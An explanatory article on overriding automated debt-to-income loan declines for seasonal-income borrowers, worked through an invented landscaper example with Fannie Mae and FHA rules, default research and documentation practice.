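# Overriding an automated loan decline for borrowers with seasonal income: when it is reasonable and how to document it

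## How a loan application comes to be declined on debt-to-income

Many lenders in the United States run loan applications through an automated underwriting system, software that combines an applicant's credit score, income, debts and other data and returns an approval, a referral to a person, or a decline. A common reason for a decline is a high debt-to-income ratio (DTI), the share of gross monthly income that would go to debt payments, including those on the new loan. People with seasonal income, which recurs each year but arrives in only some months, can be declined even if they earn enough over the year, because the system may have the wrong monthly income for them. An employee of the lender may then correct the figure or override the decline.

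In this invented example, a landscaper who is paid only from April to November earns $48,000 a year and applies for a mortgage. A bookkeeper at the same firm earns the same amount in twelve equal payments and applies to the same lender for the same loan. The bookkeeper's application is simpler and follows the ordinary path from form to decision.

### From the form to the ratio

On the form, the bookkeeper lists an employer, income, debts and savings, which the lender then has to check. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, a mortgage lender must make a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay, and must verify the income it relies on using third-party records such as tax returns, W-2 forms, payroll statements or bank records. *Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling*, the rule's text in the eCFR, lists eight things the lender must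 consider, including current debts, credit history, and either the DTI or the residual income, which is the money left over each month after debt payments.

The lender also orders a credit report and a score. Then someone on the staff, or software working from payroll data, reduces the income documents to a single number, the qualifying income: the monthly figure that the lender accepts for computing the ratio. For the bookkeeper this is one line of arithmetic, $48,000 ÷ 12 = $4,000. (For the landscaper it takes rules about averaging.) The formula is short:

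DTI = monthly debt payments, including the new loan ÷ gross monthly income

"Gross" means before tax. In *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025), Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, counts the following as debt payments: the housing payment with property taxes and insurance, credit card and lease payments, alimony and child support that will run for more than ten months, and instalment debts with more than ten months to go. An instalment debt that ends sooner counts only if its payments significantly affect the borrower's ability to meet other obligations.

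Suppose the new mortgage would cost the bookkeeper $1,200 a month with taxes and insurance, and the bookkeeper already pays $340 a month on a car loan and a $60 minimum on a credit card. The total is $1,600, or 40 percent of the bookkeeper's $4,000 monthly income. Suppose the bookkeeper also has six payments of $150 a month left on a furniture loan. The ratio stays at 40 percent if the underwriter leaves this loan out, but rises to 43.75 percent if the underwriter counts it, which is above some lenders' limit of 43 percent.

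A mistake in income, the ratio's denominator, does more damage than one in debt. If monthly income is entered as $3,000 instead of $4,000, the same $1,600 of debt gives a ratio of 53 percent instead of 40. That puts the borrower above Fannie Mae's ordinary ceiling, although their finances have not changed.

### The score, the model and the limit

Lending staff sometimes use "the credit-scoring model" to mean whatever declined an applicant on DTI, whether that was a credit score, an underwriting model or a fixed limit. It matters which of these produced the decline, and it usually wasn't the credit-scoring model.

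A credit score estimates the risk of non-payment from the credit file. *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter in the 2007 credit-card examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, describes how the best-known American version, the FICO score, works. Lenders send credit bureaus data, mostly on types of credit, balances and payment histories, and the bureaus also hold public records such as bankruptcies. A statistical model uses this information to calculate a score from 300 to 850, which ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind in the next 24 months. The file normally contains no salary, so the score cannot take DTI into account. If the landscaper and the bookkeeper have borrowed and repaid alike, they have the same score, regardless of when they are paid during the year.

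The FDIC also describes application scores, which a lender builds by giving points to answers on the form, such as income level, years in the job, and renting or owning. A lender may well call an application score a credit score in conversation, so anyone who wants to challenge "the score" first needs to find out which one it is.

An underwriting model, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, weighs credit history together with the rest of the file. In July 2017, Fannie Mae changed the software so that more loans with a DTI between 45 and 50 percent would pass. Its announcement, *Desktop Underwriter update helps lenders better serve creditworthy borrowers*, describes DTI as "one factor, among many". It compares three illustrative borrowers with the same income and purchase price, whose loans carry roughly equal risk. All three pass, including the one with the highest DTI, 48 percent, who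 also has a stronger credit history and the largest reserves. Fannie Mae expected the change to turn three to four percent of recent applications into approvals. Only the model's weights had changed for those applicants, so a model's result depends on its weights as well as on the borrower.

An applicant's other strengths cannot offset a fixed debt-to-income (DTI) limit. Desktop Underwriter's maximum is 50 percent, so an applicant at 51 percent does not qualify, even with a spotless history.

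A person who claims to override the credit-scoring model on debt-to-income (DTI) is nearly always either disagreeing with how an underwriting model weighed the file or setting aside a limit. Disagreeing with the underwriting model requires evidence that it lacked or gave too little weight, while setting aside a limit requires authority over that limit, which the lender may not have. If the limit belongs to Fannie Mae, a lender that approves the loan anyway has to keep the loan or find another buyer.

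### Where the limits come from

The best-known DTI limit, 43 percent, was part of the general definition of a "qualified mortgage", a loan that the law presumes the borrower can repay. That presumption greatly reduces the lender's legal risk. After the financial crisis, Congress required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) put that duty into detailed rules from 2014, which included the definition.

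Even then, a lender could go above 43 percent if it accepted more liability. The limit also did not apply to large parts of the market. Dannels, Frame and colleagues write in *Highly indebted FHA borrowers at special risk as COVID-19 forbearance ends* that the CFPB temporarily waived it for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac held or guaranteed, and that the Dodd-Frank Act exempted loans with government insurance.

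The CFPB then replaced the 43 percent limit with thresholds based on the loan's price, in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2020) on 29 December. The new definition applies to applications received on or after 1 March 2021, according to the official commentary in CFPB's *Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling*. The test now compares the loan's annual percentage rate with the average rate that prime borrowers pay on a similar loan. For a first mortgage of $110,260 or more (a figure that rises with inflation), the gap must be less than 2.25 percentage points; the limit is higher for smaller loans. The bureau reasoned that price is a more holistic and flexible measure of ability to repay than DTI alone, according to the home builders' association's summary, NAHB's *CFPB Issues Final Qualified Mortgage Rules* (2020).

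A loan officer who tells an applicant today that federal law forbids a DTI above 43 percent is therefore wrong on two counts. Lenders must still consider either DTI or residual income, but the law sets no numerical limit for either. The rules may change again. In June, Furlan Nunes (2026) reported in *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB* that the bureau was preparing to ask for comment on its mortgage rules, and that industry experts expected some flexibility on ability to repay for small lenders.

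The limits that stop applications now come from the bodies that buy or insure the loans, and from lenders themselves. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages with small down payments, limits two ratios when a person underwrites the application. These are the housing payment divided by income, and the full DTI. *Mortgagee Letter 2014-02* (2014), from FHA's parent department, HUD, set the current limits. They start at 31 and 43 percent and rise for borrowers with compensating factors, which are documented strengths, such as savings, that offset a weakness in the application. These limits still applied in July 2026, according to *FHA Debt-to-Income Ratio*, a guide by the mortgage lender Lower. FHA publishes no single maximum for applications that go through TOTAL, its automated scorecard.

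Lenders may add stricter limits of their own, called overlays. FCM TPO, for example, lists its overlays in *FHA Overlays* (2026). Fannie Mae allows lenders that sell it loans to set overlays, provided the lenders meet its minimum requirements and treat similar loans the same way.

| Whose limit | Route | Highest DTI | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | By hand | 36% | Standard |
| Fannie Mae | By hand | 45% | Required credit score and reserves |
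| Fannie Mae | Desktop Underwriter | 50% | The model may stop lower on a given file |
| HUD, for FHA loans | By hand | 43% | Housing payment up to 31% of income |
| HUD, for FHA loans | By hand | 47% | Housing up to 37%, score of 580 or more, one compensating factor |
| HUD, for FHA loans | By hand | 50% | Housing up to 40%, score of 580 or more, two compensating factors |
| FCM TPO, for FHA loans | Automated approval, score 580–619 | 55% | Lender's own cap |
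| FCM TPO, for FHA loans | No automated approval | 43% | Score of 620 or more; a higher ratio needs three months' payments in savings, among other things |

The bookkeeper's 40 percent debt-to-income ratio, with housing at 30 percent, meets the limits in most of these rows. It fails the first, and if a person underwrote the loan manually for Fannie Mae, the bookkeeper would need the credit score and reserves listed in the second. The same application can pass at one lender and fail at another without either lender making a mistake.

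The process described above applies to mortgages. For car and personal loans, the lender usually sets its own DTI limit, so it has more freedom to make exceptions, and applicants can find less published information about the limit.

### What follows a flag

A lending system returns a DTI flag when the ratio exceeds the lender's limit. Some systems then decline the application outright, while others refer it to a person. Some lenders do this by design. For example, the FDIC describes cut-off bands, which are ranges of scores within which an applicant gets a further review by judgment. In FHA lending, when TOTAL returns a "Refer", the lender must underwrite the application manually, as FHA's *Manual Underwriting of the Borrower* (2016) sets out. A person then assesses the whole application under a separate written set of rules.

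The lender can also offer a smaller loan. The largest monthly mortgage payment the lender can allow is the DTI limit times the applicant's monthly income, minus other monthly debt payments. If the bookkeeper had asked for a mortgage costing $1,500 a month, the DTI would have been ($1,500 + $400) ÷ $4,000, or 47.5 percent. A lender with a 45 percent limit could instead offer a loan with a monthly payment of 0.45 × $4,000 − $400 = $1,400. This is sensible if the income figure is right, but if the figure is too low, the loan will be smaller than the applicant's income supports, and nobody may check the figure because the applicant has received an offer.

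A loan officer and an underwriter will probably both handle a flagged file. The loan officer deals with the applicant, gathers the documents and often learns things the form has no field for. The underwriter assesses the file and decides. For FHA loans, HUD's *Final Underwriting Decision (Manual)* (2016) makes the underwriter, acting on the lender's behalf, ultimately responsible for the decision. A loan officer on these loans can argue for an override and supply evidence for it, but cannot grant one. At a small lender, or on a small personal loan, one employee may do both jobs.

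Strictly, an override is a human decision that departs from the system's result when the inputs are correct. Replacing a wrong income figure and running the system again is an input correction, which requires different paperwork. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference on risk management, classifies overrides by their effect on risk. In a low-side override, the lender accepts an application that the system would reject, and in a high-side override, the lender rejects one that the system would accept, as when an underwriter declines an approved applicant after learning that the employer is about to close.

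The terms "low-side" and "high-side" override can be confusing in DTI cases because they refer to the applicant's position relative to a cut-off score, where higher is better, while a lower DTI is better. Approving an applicant whose DTI is too high is therefore a *low-side* override. A seasonal worker whose DTI is correctly calculated but high would need this kind of override.

### How well the ratio predicts default

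A DTI above the limit predicts default less strongly than the ratio's prominence suggests, though more strongly than raw default rates suggest. If it were strong evidence of default, there would be little reason to override a decline based on it.

Raw delinquency rates vary little with DTI. The figures here come from loan-level data on home-purchase mortgages made between the start of 2013 and July 2019, published by Ginnie Mae, the federal agency that guarantees securities backed by FHA loans. Of the loans with a DTI of up to 35 percent, 5.6 percent fell at least three months behind within their first 60 months, compared with 7.6 percent of those with DTIs of 35 to 45 percent and 6.9 percent of those with DTIs above 50 percent. Among the same borrowers, the rate varied much more with credit score, from 3.3 percent for scores above 780 to 12 percent for scores below 620.

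In a simple regression on these loans, a typical difference in credit score mattered three times as much as a typical difference in DTI. Raising the DTI by one standard deviation, 9.1 points from an average of 41.7, added about 1.3 percentage points to the likelihood of default. Lowering the credit score by one standard deviation, 47 points from an average of 680, added about 3.9 percentage points. Among borrowers with high DTIs and high scores, 5 percent defaulted, compared with 11 percent of those with low DTIs and low scores.

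A somewhat newer estimate, which the Dallas Fed published in September 2020, shows a larger effect from DTI. Dannels and colleagues used the housing department's records on FHA loans from 2004 to 2018 and counted a loan as defaulted if it fell 90 days behind within three years. In the raw figures for loans from 2004 to 2007, borrowers with a DTI of 50 or more did as well as those at 36 or less. But lenders often approve a high DTI because something else in the file is strong, which hides the effect of the debt. When the researchers held credit score, loan purpose and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) constant, predicted default rose with DTI. Compared with the lowest group, it was 2 to 4 percentage points higher for a DTI between 36 and 43, and 4 to 6 points higher for a DTI of 43 or more.

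The state of the economy explains at least part of the gap between the two results. The Dallas group found the effect strongest for loans that went through the housing bust and weaker for those made from 2012 to 2015, when the recovery probably hid the risk. The Ginnie Mae sample begins in 2013 and contains no loans from the bust, so its three-to-one comparison describes good years. DTI measures how much lost income a household can absorb before it misses a payment, and bad years test that capacity.

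Lenders have to set a DTI limit somewhere, but applicants just above it closely resemble those just below, which matters when deciding on an override. Within the group at 43 percent or more, Dannels and colleagues found that going to 50 or above added less than one further point to default risk. That pattern shows no sharp jump in risk at 50 percent. In the Ginnie Mae regression, two extra points of DTI, such as 47 percent against a limit of 45, correspond to roughly 0.3 percentage points of default risk, which a moderately better credit score would outweigh.

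Both data sets contain only loans that some lender approved, so neither can show how declined applicants with high DTIs would have fared, and those applicants probably had fewer strengths to offset the debt. The estimates also depend on an accurate income figure. If $3,000 is entered for a person who earns $4,000, a true ratio of 40 percent becomes 53 percent, and the higher figure adds nothing to what the true ratio indicates about that person's risk.

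## How seasonal pay distorts the debt-to-income ratio

Seasonal pay routinely causes errors in the debt-to-income ratio. The ratio requires one figure for monthly income, but a person who earns a full wage for eight months and nothing for four has no typical month to take it from. The employee or program calculating the figure must choose which pay to count and how many months to divide it by. Either choice can determine whether the applicant meets a lender's limit.

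### What counts as seasonal income

Lenders can rely on seasonal income for a long loan because it recurs, and two past seasons are evidence that there will be a third. Other kinds of income can look much the same on a few months of payslips, but lenders apply different rules to them.

Part-time work means short hours, usually year-round. CFPB's *Appendix Q to Part 1026*, a former federal standard for calculating income, defined a part-time job as one that takes under 40 hours a week and supplements regular employment. Its examples of seasonal work, umpiring baseball games in summer and working in a department store over the holidays, are often part-time too. The landscaper works full hours at a main job, but only for part of the year.

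Irregular income rises and falls without following the calendar. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-3.3-01, Base Income* (2026), an hourly wage with fluctuating hours is "variable base income", and the lender needs only a 12-month history of it. Seasonal income needs a two-year history. Either kind could include one winter without income, so a lender needs to see at least a second winter to tell them apart.

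Self-employed borrowers may also have seasonal income, but the lender uses the profit on their tax returns instead of wages. The CFPB's appendix set the threshold for self-employment at owning 25 percent of the business. A landscaper who owns the firm may keep paying for trucks and storage all winter, so the firm's revenue would overstate the owner's income.

Seasonal income is most easily confused with declining income. In December, a landscaper's recent bank statements look like those of someone who has just lost a job. Comparing December's income with the previous December's, rather than with November's, can show whether the drop is seasonal.

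Some jobs fit these categories badly. A teacher whose annual contract pays $60,000 in ten monthly payments of $6,000 earns a yearly salary, though the lack of pay in July and August makes it look seasonal. An older conversion table in Fannie Mae's guide divides annual pay by 12 but uses monthly pay unchanged. An underwriter would therefore get $5,000 a month for this teacher from the annual line and $6,000 from the monthly line. With monthly debt payments of $2,000, the ratio is 40 percent or 33 percent. The 33 percent ratio is wrong, but no flag will draw attention to it because it favours the borrower.

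Fishing income is harder to classify. If the fishery opens on similar dates each year, the income is seasonal, but pay that depends on the catch is also irregular, and a fisher who owns a quarter of the business is also self-employed. Suppose a self-employed fisher made $70,000 two years ago and $50,000 last year. With the same $2,000 of monthly debt payments, the ratio is 40 percent using the two-year average of $5,000 a month and 48 percent using last year's $4,167. The CFPB's appendix required the more recent figure when a self-employed borrower's earnings were falling. That seems right for a fisher whose stock is shrinking and too harsh for one who had a single bad year, but an underwriter cannot distinguish the two cases from two tax returns.

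A ski instructor in a first season has the opposite problem. The job is clearly seasonal, but nothing yet shows that the income will recur. Dividing $24,000 in winter earnings by 12 gives $2,000 a month, but this average assumes the instructor will work a second winter. If a lender cannot establish from the documents that the income is stable, Fannie Mae's *B3-3.1-01, General Income Information* (2026) requires the lender to remove it and run the application again, so the instructor's winter pay counts as zero.

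### The landscaper's flag

In this example, the landscaper earns $7,200 a month before tax from April to November, or $57,600 a year, instead of the $48,000 used in the comparison with the bookkeeper. The landscaper earned the same amount in each of the two previous years. Monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, would be $2,000. The lender's debt-to-income limit is 43 percent.

Suppose the landscaper applies at the end of June. The latest payslip shows $21,600 for the year to date. The lender's software divides this by six months to get $3,600 a month, calculates a DTI of 55.6 percent, and flags the application.

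The same method works for the bookkeeper, whose pay in the first six months is similar to pay in the last six. But it counts three of the landscaper's four months without pay and only three of the eight months with pay. An annual average, $57,600 ÷ 12, gives the landscaper an income of $4,800 a month and a DTI of 41.7 percent, which is within the limit.

Seasonal pay can also lead to a false approval if an underwriter treats the landscaper's current $7,200 a month as year-round income. The DTI is then 27.8 percent, and a 43 percent limit would allow debt payments of $3,096 a month, which is 64.5 percent of the landscaper's average monthly income.

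### Fannie Mae's rule and its divisor

In March 2026, Fannie Mae introduced a specific calculation for seasonal income, marked as new policy in the chart in its *Income Assessment Simplified*. Lenders could use it immediately and must use it for applications dated 1 June 2026 or later, according to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-02)* (2026). The calculation therefore applies to the landscaper's application if the lender plans to sell the loan to Fannie Mae.

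Fannie Mae's *B3-3.3-08, Seasonal Income* (2026) requires the borrower to have at least two years' history of the income. The lender must confirm the employment verbally with the employer, but need not verify that the income will continue unless it has reason to doubt that. The lender calculates qualifying income by averaging year-to-date income, "when present", with the previous two years' earnings.

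That instruction leaves out the number of months to divide by. By the end of June, the landscaper has earned $57,600 + $57,600 + $21,600 = $136,800 over the two previous years and the current year to date. Dividing by the 30 calendar months in that period gives $4,560 a month and a DTI of 43.9 percent. Dividing by the 19 months the landscaper worked gives $7,200 a month again and a DTI of 27.8 percent.

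Older wording elsewhere in the guide supports averaging income over calendar months. Fannie Mae's *B3-3.1-01, General Income Information* (2024) uses the example of a borrower who receives an annual bonus in March. The lender should divide the bonus by 12, because dividing it by the three months from January through March gives "a much higher, inaccurate monthly average". The same reasoning applies to wages that have to last all year, so calendar months are the sensible reading for seasonal pay, though a lender has to infer this.

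The landscaper's result still depends on the application date when income is divided by calendar months. The table applies two methods to the same job, pay and debts.

| Application at the end of | DTI from year-to-date pay alone | DTI from year-to-date pay and two previous years |
|---|---|---|
| March | No income yet | 41.7% |
| April | 111.1% | 45.8% |
| May | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| June | 55.6% | 43.9% |
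| July | 48.6% | 43.1% |
| August | 44.4% | 42.3% |
| September | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| October | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| November | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| December | 41.7% | 41.7% |

Fannie Mae's average is much steadier than year-to-date pay alone because two complete years outweigh the partial one. But the partial year still begins with three months without pay, which keep the average too low until September. After that, it is slightly too high until December. The bonus example suggests a correction for November. By then the landscaper has earned the whole year's pay, so the current year should count as 12 months instead of 11, which brings the DTI back to 41.7 percent.

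At the end of March, the landscaper has no year-to-date income, so on a natural reading of "when present" the lender averages only the two previous years, and the application passes at 41.7 percent. A month later, the application fails at 45.8 percent, even though the landscaper is back at work and has earned $7,200. It keeps failing until August, although in July the debt payments are over the limit by less than $3 a month.

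These failures result from the lender's own 43 percent limit. Every figure in the right-hand column would be acceptable under Desktop Underwriter's 50 percent maximum, though the model could still decline the application for other reasons. A ratio based only on year-to-date pay would exceed even that maximum until July.

Averaging income over the last 12 months would remove the effect of the date, because any 12 consecutive months include one full season's worth of pay. At the end of June, they would include five months' pay from last season and three from this one, again totaling $57,600. Fannie Mae already permits a similar calculation for variable base income, in which a lender multiplies average monthly hours over at least the last 12 months by the current hourly rate. If the landscaper works 200 hours a month in season at $36 an hour, the 12-month average is 133.3 hours, which gives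 an income of $4,800 a month and a debt-to-income ratio of 41.7 percent.

In June, then, labelling the landscaper's wages "variable" instead of "seasonal" would turn a fail into a pass. But Fannie Mae has a separate rule for seasonal income, and these wages plainly fall under it. The 12-month figure is better used as a check. If it differs from the prescribed average even though pay has not changed from one season to the next, the difference comes from which months each average covers.

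The break in employment can raise a second concern. Fannie Mae's *B3-3.2-02, Standards for Employment-Related Income* (2026) warns that borrowers with gaps in the last 12 months may appear to have unstable employment, and requires lenders to analyse the current job carefully. The landscaper has a four-month gap every year, so a program that looks for gaps will always find one. However, Fannie Mae's *Top Trending Selling FAQs* (2026), updated in October, confirms that a gap of more than 30 days can be acceptable after that analysis. Fannie Mae also exempts seasonal work from the one-month limit on gaps that applies to some people with several jobs.

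### The older federal standard

Before Fannie Mae's new calculation, many lenders also had to follow the CFPB's Appendix Q, which set out how to calculate income and debts for the old 43 percent limit on qualified mortgages. The appendix fell out of use along with that limit. Under it, a lender could count seasonal income if it documented that the borrower had worked the same job for the past two years and expected to be rehired next season. The landscaper would have met the first condition easily and the second with a letter from the employer.

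The appendix required two-year averages for overtime, bonuses and commission, but gave no formula for seasonal pay. If its standards did not resolve how to treat some income, a lender could exclude that income or follow guidance from a body such as Fannie Mae. However, under the appendix, lenders were not to restrict their consideration of part-time and seasonal income, because many low- and moderate-income families depend on it.

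Unlike the old standard in Appendix Q, Fannie Mae's current rule doesn't require a lender to document that the landscaper expects to return, but it also doesn't let the lender choose its own average. A loan officer who learned the trade under Appendix Q may still ask for a rehire letter. That does no harm, and the letter helps if the lender has some reason to doubt that the work will resume.

### Unemployment benefits in the off-season

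Some seasonal workers draw unemployment benefits while they are laid off, and a lender may be able to count these as income. An earlier version of Fannie Mae's guide required lenders to verify that the benefits were clearly associated with seasonal layoffs, were likely to recur, and appeared on the borrower's signed federal tax returns. The March 2026 changes require lenders to average stable benefits over 24 months and falling benefits over 12, according to Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Income Assessment Policy Updates* (2026), a notice from a large mortgage company.

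The landscaper's figures above include no benefits. If the landscaper had drawn $1,200 a month through each of the last two winters, the total of $9,600 would average $400 a month over 24 months. Adding this to the June average of $4,560 gives $4,960 and a DTI of 40.3 percent, which is within the limit. If last winter's benefits had fallen to $800 a month, the lender would average only the last 12 months and add $267, for a DTI of 41.4 percent. In either case, a loan officer who asked about the winter months would have found enough income to remove the flag.

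However, a lender cannot treat the winter layoff as temporary leave. Fannie Mae's *B3-3.3-09, Temporary Leave Income* (2026) excludes any employer-initiated furlough or layoff, even if the worker has a return date. A laid-off seasonal worker therefore cannot use this rule to count savings towards income, as a borrower on leave may. In Fannie Mae's example, a borrower who normally earns $6,000 a month receives $2,000 while on leave and will have $12,000 in liquid savings left after the purchase. Regular pay resumes four months after the first mortgage payment, so the lender divides the savings by four and adds $3,000 a month, for a qualifying income of $5,000.

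The landscaper's winter also lasts four months, but savings add nothing to the landscaper's qualifying income. The difference makes some sense because the seasonal average already spreads the summer's pay over the winter. But a lender who uses that average assumes the landscaper has saved the pay, whereas the leave calculation requires the lender to verify the money.

### The budget behind the average

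A correct average fixes the ratio, but the household must still pay the mortgage in months without income. In a working month, the landscaper takes home $5,800 of the $7,200. The household spends $3,800 every month, including the $2,000 in debt payments. It can save $2,000 in each working month and must draw $3,800 from savings in each winter month. Over the year, it takes home $46,400 and spends $45,600, which leaves $800.

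The next table shows the household's bank balance from the start of a season on 1 April, when the account is empty. In the second case, work stops a month early, at the end of October. In the third, the season is normal, but the down payment and closing costs use up the $6,000 saved by the end of June.

| End of | Normal season | Season ends in October | Savings spent at closing in June |
|---|---|---|---|
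| April | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| May | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| June | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| July | $8,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| August | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| September | $12,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| October | $14,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| November | $16,000 | $10,200 | $10,000 |
| December | $12,200 | $6,400 | $6,200 |
| January | $8,400 | $2,600 | $2,400 |
| February | $4,600 | −$1,200 | −$1,400 |
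| March | $800 | −$5,000 | −$5,200 |

Even in a normal season, the household ends November with $16,000 and needs $15,200 of it to get through the winter. One car repair in August could use up the $800 difference.

If the season is one month shorter, the household runs out of money in February and is $5,000 short by the end of March. The DTI changes much less. It rises to 47.6 percent on that year's income alone, but averaging the short year with two normal ones gives 43.5 percent, less than two points above the usual figure. Averaging over several years protects an applicant from being judged on one bad season, but it also smooths out the effect of that season, so the lender learns little from the ratio about whether the household could get through one.

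Spending the savings at closing has almost the same effect as losing a month's work. The landscaper's job, debts and DTI are unchanged, but the account is empty by February of the first winter. The purchase itself can create the shortfall, so savings on a June bank statement are reassuring only if they will still be there after closing.

A colleague who earned the same $57,600 in twelve equal payments would have the same DTI of 41.7 percent and the same $800 left at the end of the year. The colleague would take home about $3,867 each month, enough to cover the month's spending without drawing on savings. Losing a month's pay would cost the landscaper an eighth of the year's income but the colleague only a twelfth. A lender can see this difference in risk only by looking at savings or a year of account records, such as the 12 months of bank data that Fannie Mae (2026) accepts for its cash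 flow assessment.

### Income swings, savings and missed payments

Research on mortgage default supports considering a borrower's cash as well as the ratio. *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, 2023) linked income records to mortgage default records for borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth, and who might therefore be expected to default by choice. Adverse events that left the household short of cash caused 70 percent of these defaults by themselves, negative equity alone caused 6 percent, and a combination of the two caused the remaining 24 percent.

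Savings appear to soften such events. *Trading Equity for Liquidity* (2019), by Diana Farrell, Kanav Bhagat and Chen Zhao of the JPMorgan Chase Institute, compared homeowners by the money they had left after closing. Those with less than one mortgage payment in the bank defaulted several times as often as those with at least three. Savings may have predicted default better than the payment's share of income, which makes up most of DTI. People who save more may also be more careful in other ways, which probably explains part of the gap.

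*Income volatility and residential mortgage delinquency across the EU* (Luis Diaz-Serrano, 2005) found in household survey data that people with more volatile incomes were more likely to fall behind on their mortgages.

None of these studies isolates people whose pay stops on schedule every winter, so their results probably overstate the danger of an ordinary off-season. The landscaper knows in April that December will bring no wages and can save for it, unlike someone who suddenly loses a job. The findings apply more directly to a season that ends a month early. Three mortgage payments in reserve would also protect the landscaper less than the colleague with steady pay, because the landscaper uses up far more than that in a normal winter. If the new mortgage is $1,500 of the $2,000 in debt payments, three payments come to $4,500, which would not quite cover the $5,000 shortfall after a short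 season.

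## Correcting the income figure, underwriting by hand, and overriding the decline

The lender's limit on debt-to-income ratio is 43 percent. In June, the landscaper's ratio is 55.6 percent using year-to-date pay and 43.9 percent using Fannie Mae's average, so the application fails either way. Approving it takes two separate steps, though a loan officer may think of both as overriding the system. The first is to correct the monthly income from $3,600 to $4,560, which requires only the documents that prove the income. The second is to approve the loan at 43.9 percent, which exceeds a limit the lender set deliberately, so someone with authority over that limit has to agree.

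### Who can change what

Lending staff can change the outcome of an application in four ways. Job titles vary between lenders, but the division of authority usually looks like this:

| Act | Who may do it | What it changes | What it leaves on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input correction | A loan officer or processor, if the underwriter accepts the new figure | The data; the system runs again under the same rules | Both figures, both results and the document behind the change |
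| Manual underwriting | An underwriter | The rules; a person applies a separate written set | The system's referral and the underwriter's own assessment |
| Policy exception | Whoever the lender's policy names, often a senior underwriter or a credit committee | The lender's own limit, for one loan | The limit, the excess, the grounds and the approver's name |
| Override | An underwriter with authority to reverse results | The system's result; the data stay the same | The system's result, the human decision and the reason |

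Policy exceptions and overrides often occur together because lenders program their written limits into their systems, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a system declines an applicant at 40 percent because its model heavily weights a short credit history. If the application meets every written limit, an underwriter who approves it overrides the result without making a policy exception. If instead the written limit is 43 percent but someone has set the software to 45, the system will approve a loan at 44 percent, and the lender will need a policy exception even though nobody has overridden anything.

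To approve the landscaper at 43.9 percent, the underwriter would have to reverse the decline and exceed the written limit by 0.9 of a percentage point. The lender could avoid both by offering a slightly smaller loan. At an income of $4,560, the limit allows debt payments of $1,960.80, so the mortgage payment would have to fall by about $39 a month.

The underwriter should correct the income figure before overriding the decline. An underwriter could leave the income at $3,600 and approve the loan at a debt-to-income ratio of 55.6 percent because the landscaper really earns more. The landscaper would get the same loan, but the lender's records would show an exception of 12.6 points. The lender also couldn't sell the loan to Fannie Mae, because 55.6 percent exceeds Desktop Underwriter's maximum of 50. Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) requires the lender to deliver the qualifying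 income from the final application along with the loan.

Corrections can also hurt the applicant. If the lender learns before closing of a new debt or a drop in income, Fannie Mae requires the lender to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio. The lender must underwrite the loan again if the ratio has risen by more than a set tolerance.

### When a correction becomes an override

A new income figure is a correction if the documents support it and the lender would calculate it the same way for any similar applicant. Whether the new figure produces an approval is irrelevant. Here are five figures that an officer might enter for the landscaper in June:

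| Monthly income entered | Where it comes from | DTI | What the entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | Year-to-date pay over six months | 55.6% | The original error |
| $4,560 | Fannie Mae's average, over 30 calendar months | 43.9% | A correction |
| $4,960 | The same average plus $400 of winter unemployment benefits | 40.3% | A correction, if the landscaper drew the benefits and can document them |
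| $4,800 | Pay over the last 12 months | 41.7% | An override in disguise |
| $7,200 | One month's pay in season | 27.8% | An override in disguise, and a false figure |

The $4,800 entry is the hardest to classify because it fairly reflects what the landscaper earns. But the lender has a prescribed method for seasonal income, and the officer dropped it only because the loan failed under it. It would be better for the officer to use the $4,800 to argue for an exception. The underwriter could then decide knowing that the ratio is 43.9 percent under the rule and 41.7 percent under another sound method. If the officer enters $4,800 instead, the system approves the loan without a decision from anyone with authority over the limit.

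The officer may ask about winter benefits only because the application was declined. That does no harm in a single case, since the reason for asking doesn't change whether the applicant receives them. But if staff recheck only declines, they will find the mistakes that hurt applicants and miss those that help them, such as an in-season wage entered as year-round pay. Even if every correction is right, the approved loans as a group will be riskier than their ratios indicate.

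In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications at a major European bank. The bank calculated ratings only from hard information, meaning recorded data rather than officers' impressions, and gave loan officers incentives based on the volume they lent. Officers had no formal discretion, but they could enter an application more than once. The researchers found that officers manipulated the ratings significantly.

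Honest corrections and manipulation both show up as repeated entries. To tell them apart, Berg and colleagues used a regression-discontinuity design in an earlier working paper, comparing applications just on either side of a cut-off. Applicants on the two sides are nearly alike, so there is no reason to expect more typing mistakes in one group. If officers were only fixing mistakes, they would make about as many extra entries on both sides. Instead, they used repeated entries to move loans over the cut-off, and did so again when the bank changed it.

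Additional trials also predicted default. Honest corrections should make a rating more accurate, so this result is hard to explain if officers were only fixing errors. The study can't show how officers without volume incentives would behave, and the bank's ratings covered more than debt and income. But a lender that pays officers by loan volume and lets them re-enter income freely has created much the same conditions.

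Desktop Underwriter has an "excessive resubmissions" message to alert lenders that an unusually high number of resubmissions may be the result of data manipulation, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022). The message doesn't affect the recommendation, and its absence doesn't mean that Fannie Mae accepts the data. A high count isn't proof of manipulation either, because Fannie Mae tells lenders to resubmit when facts change. The landscaper's first correction differs from manipulation because the officer can point to the document and the rule behind it. A lender can ask for the same support for every later entry.

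### Fannie Mae's "Refer with Caution"

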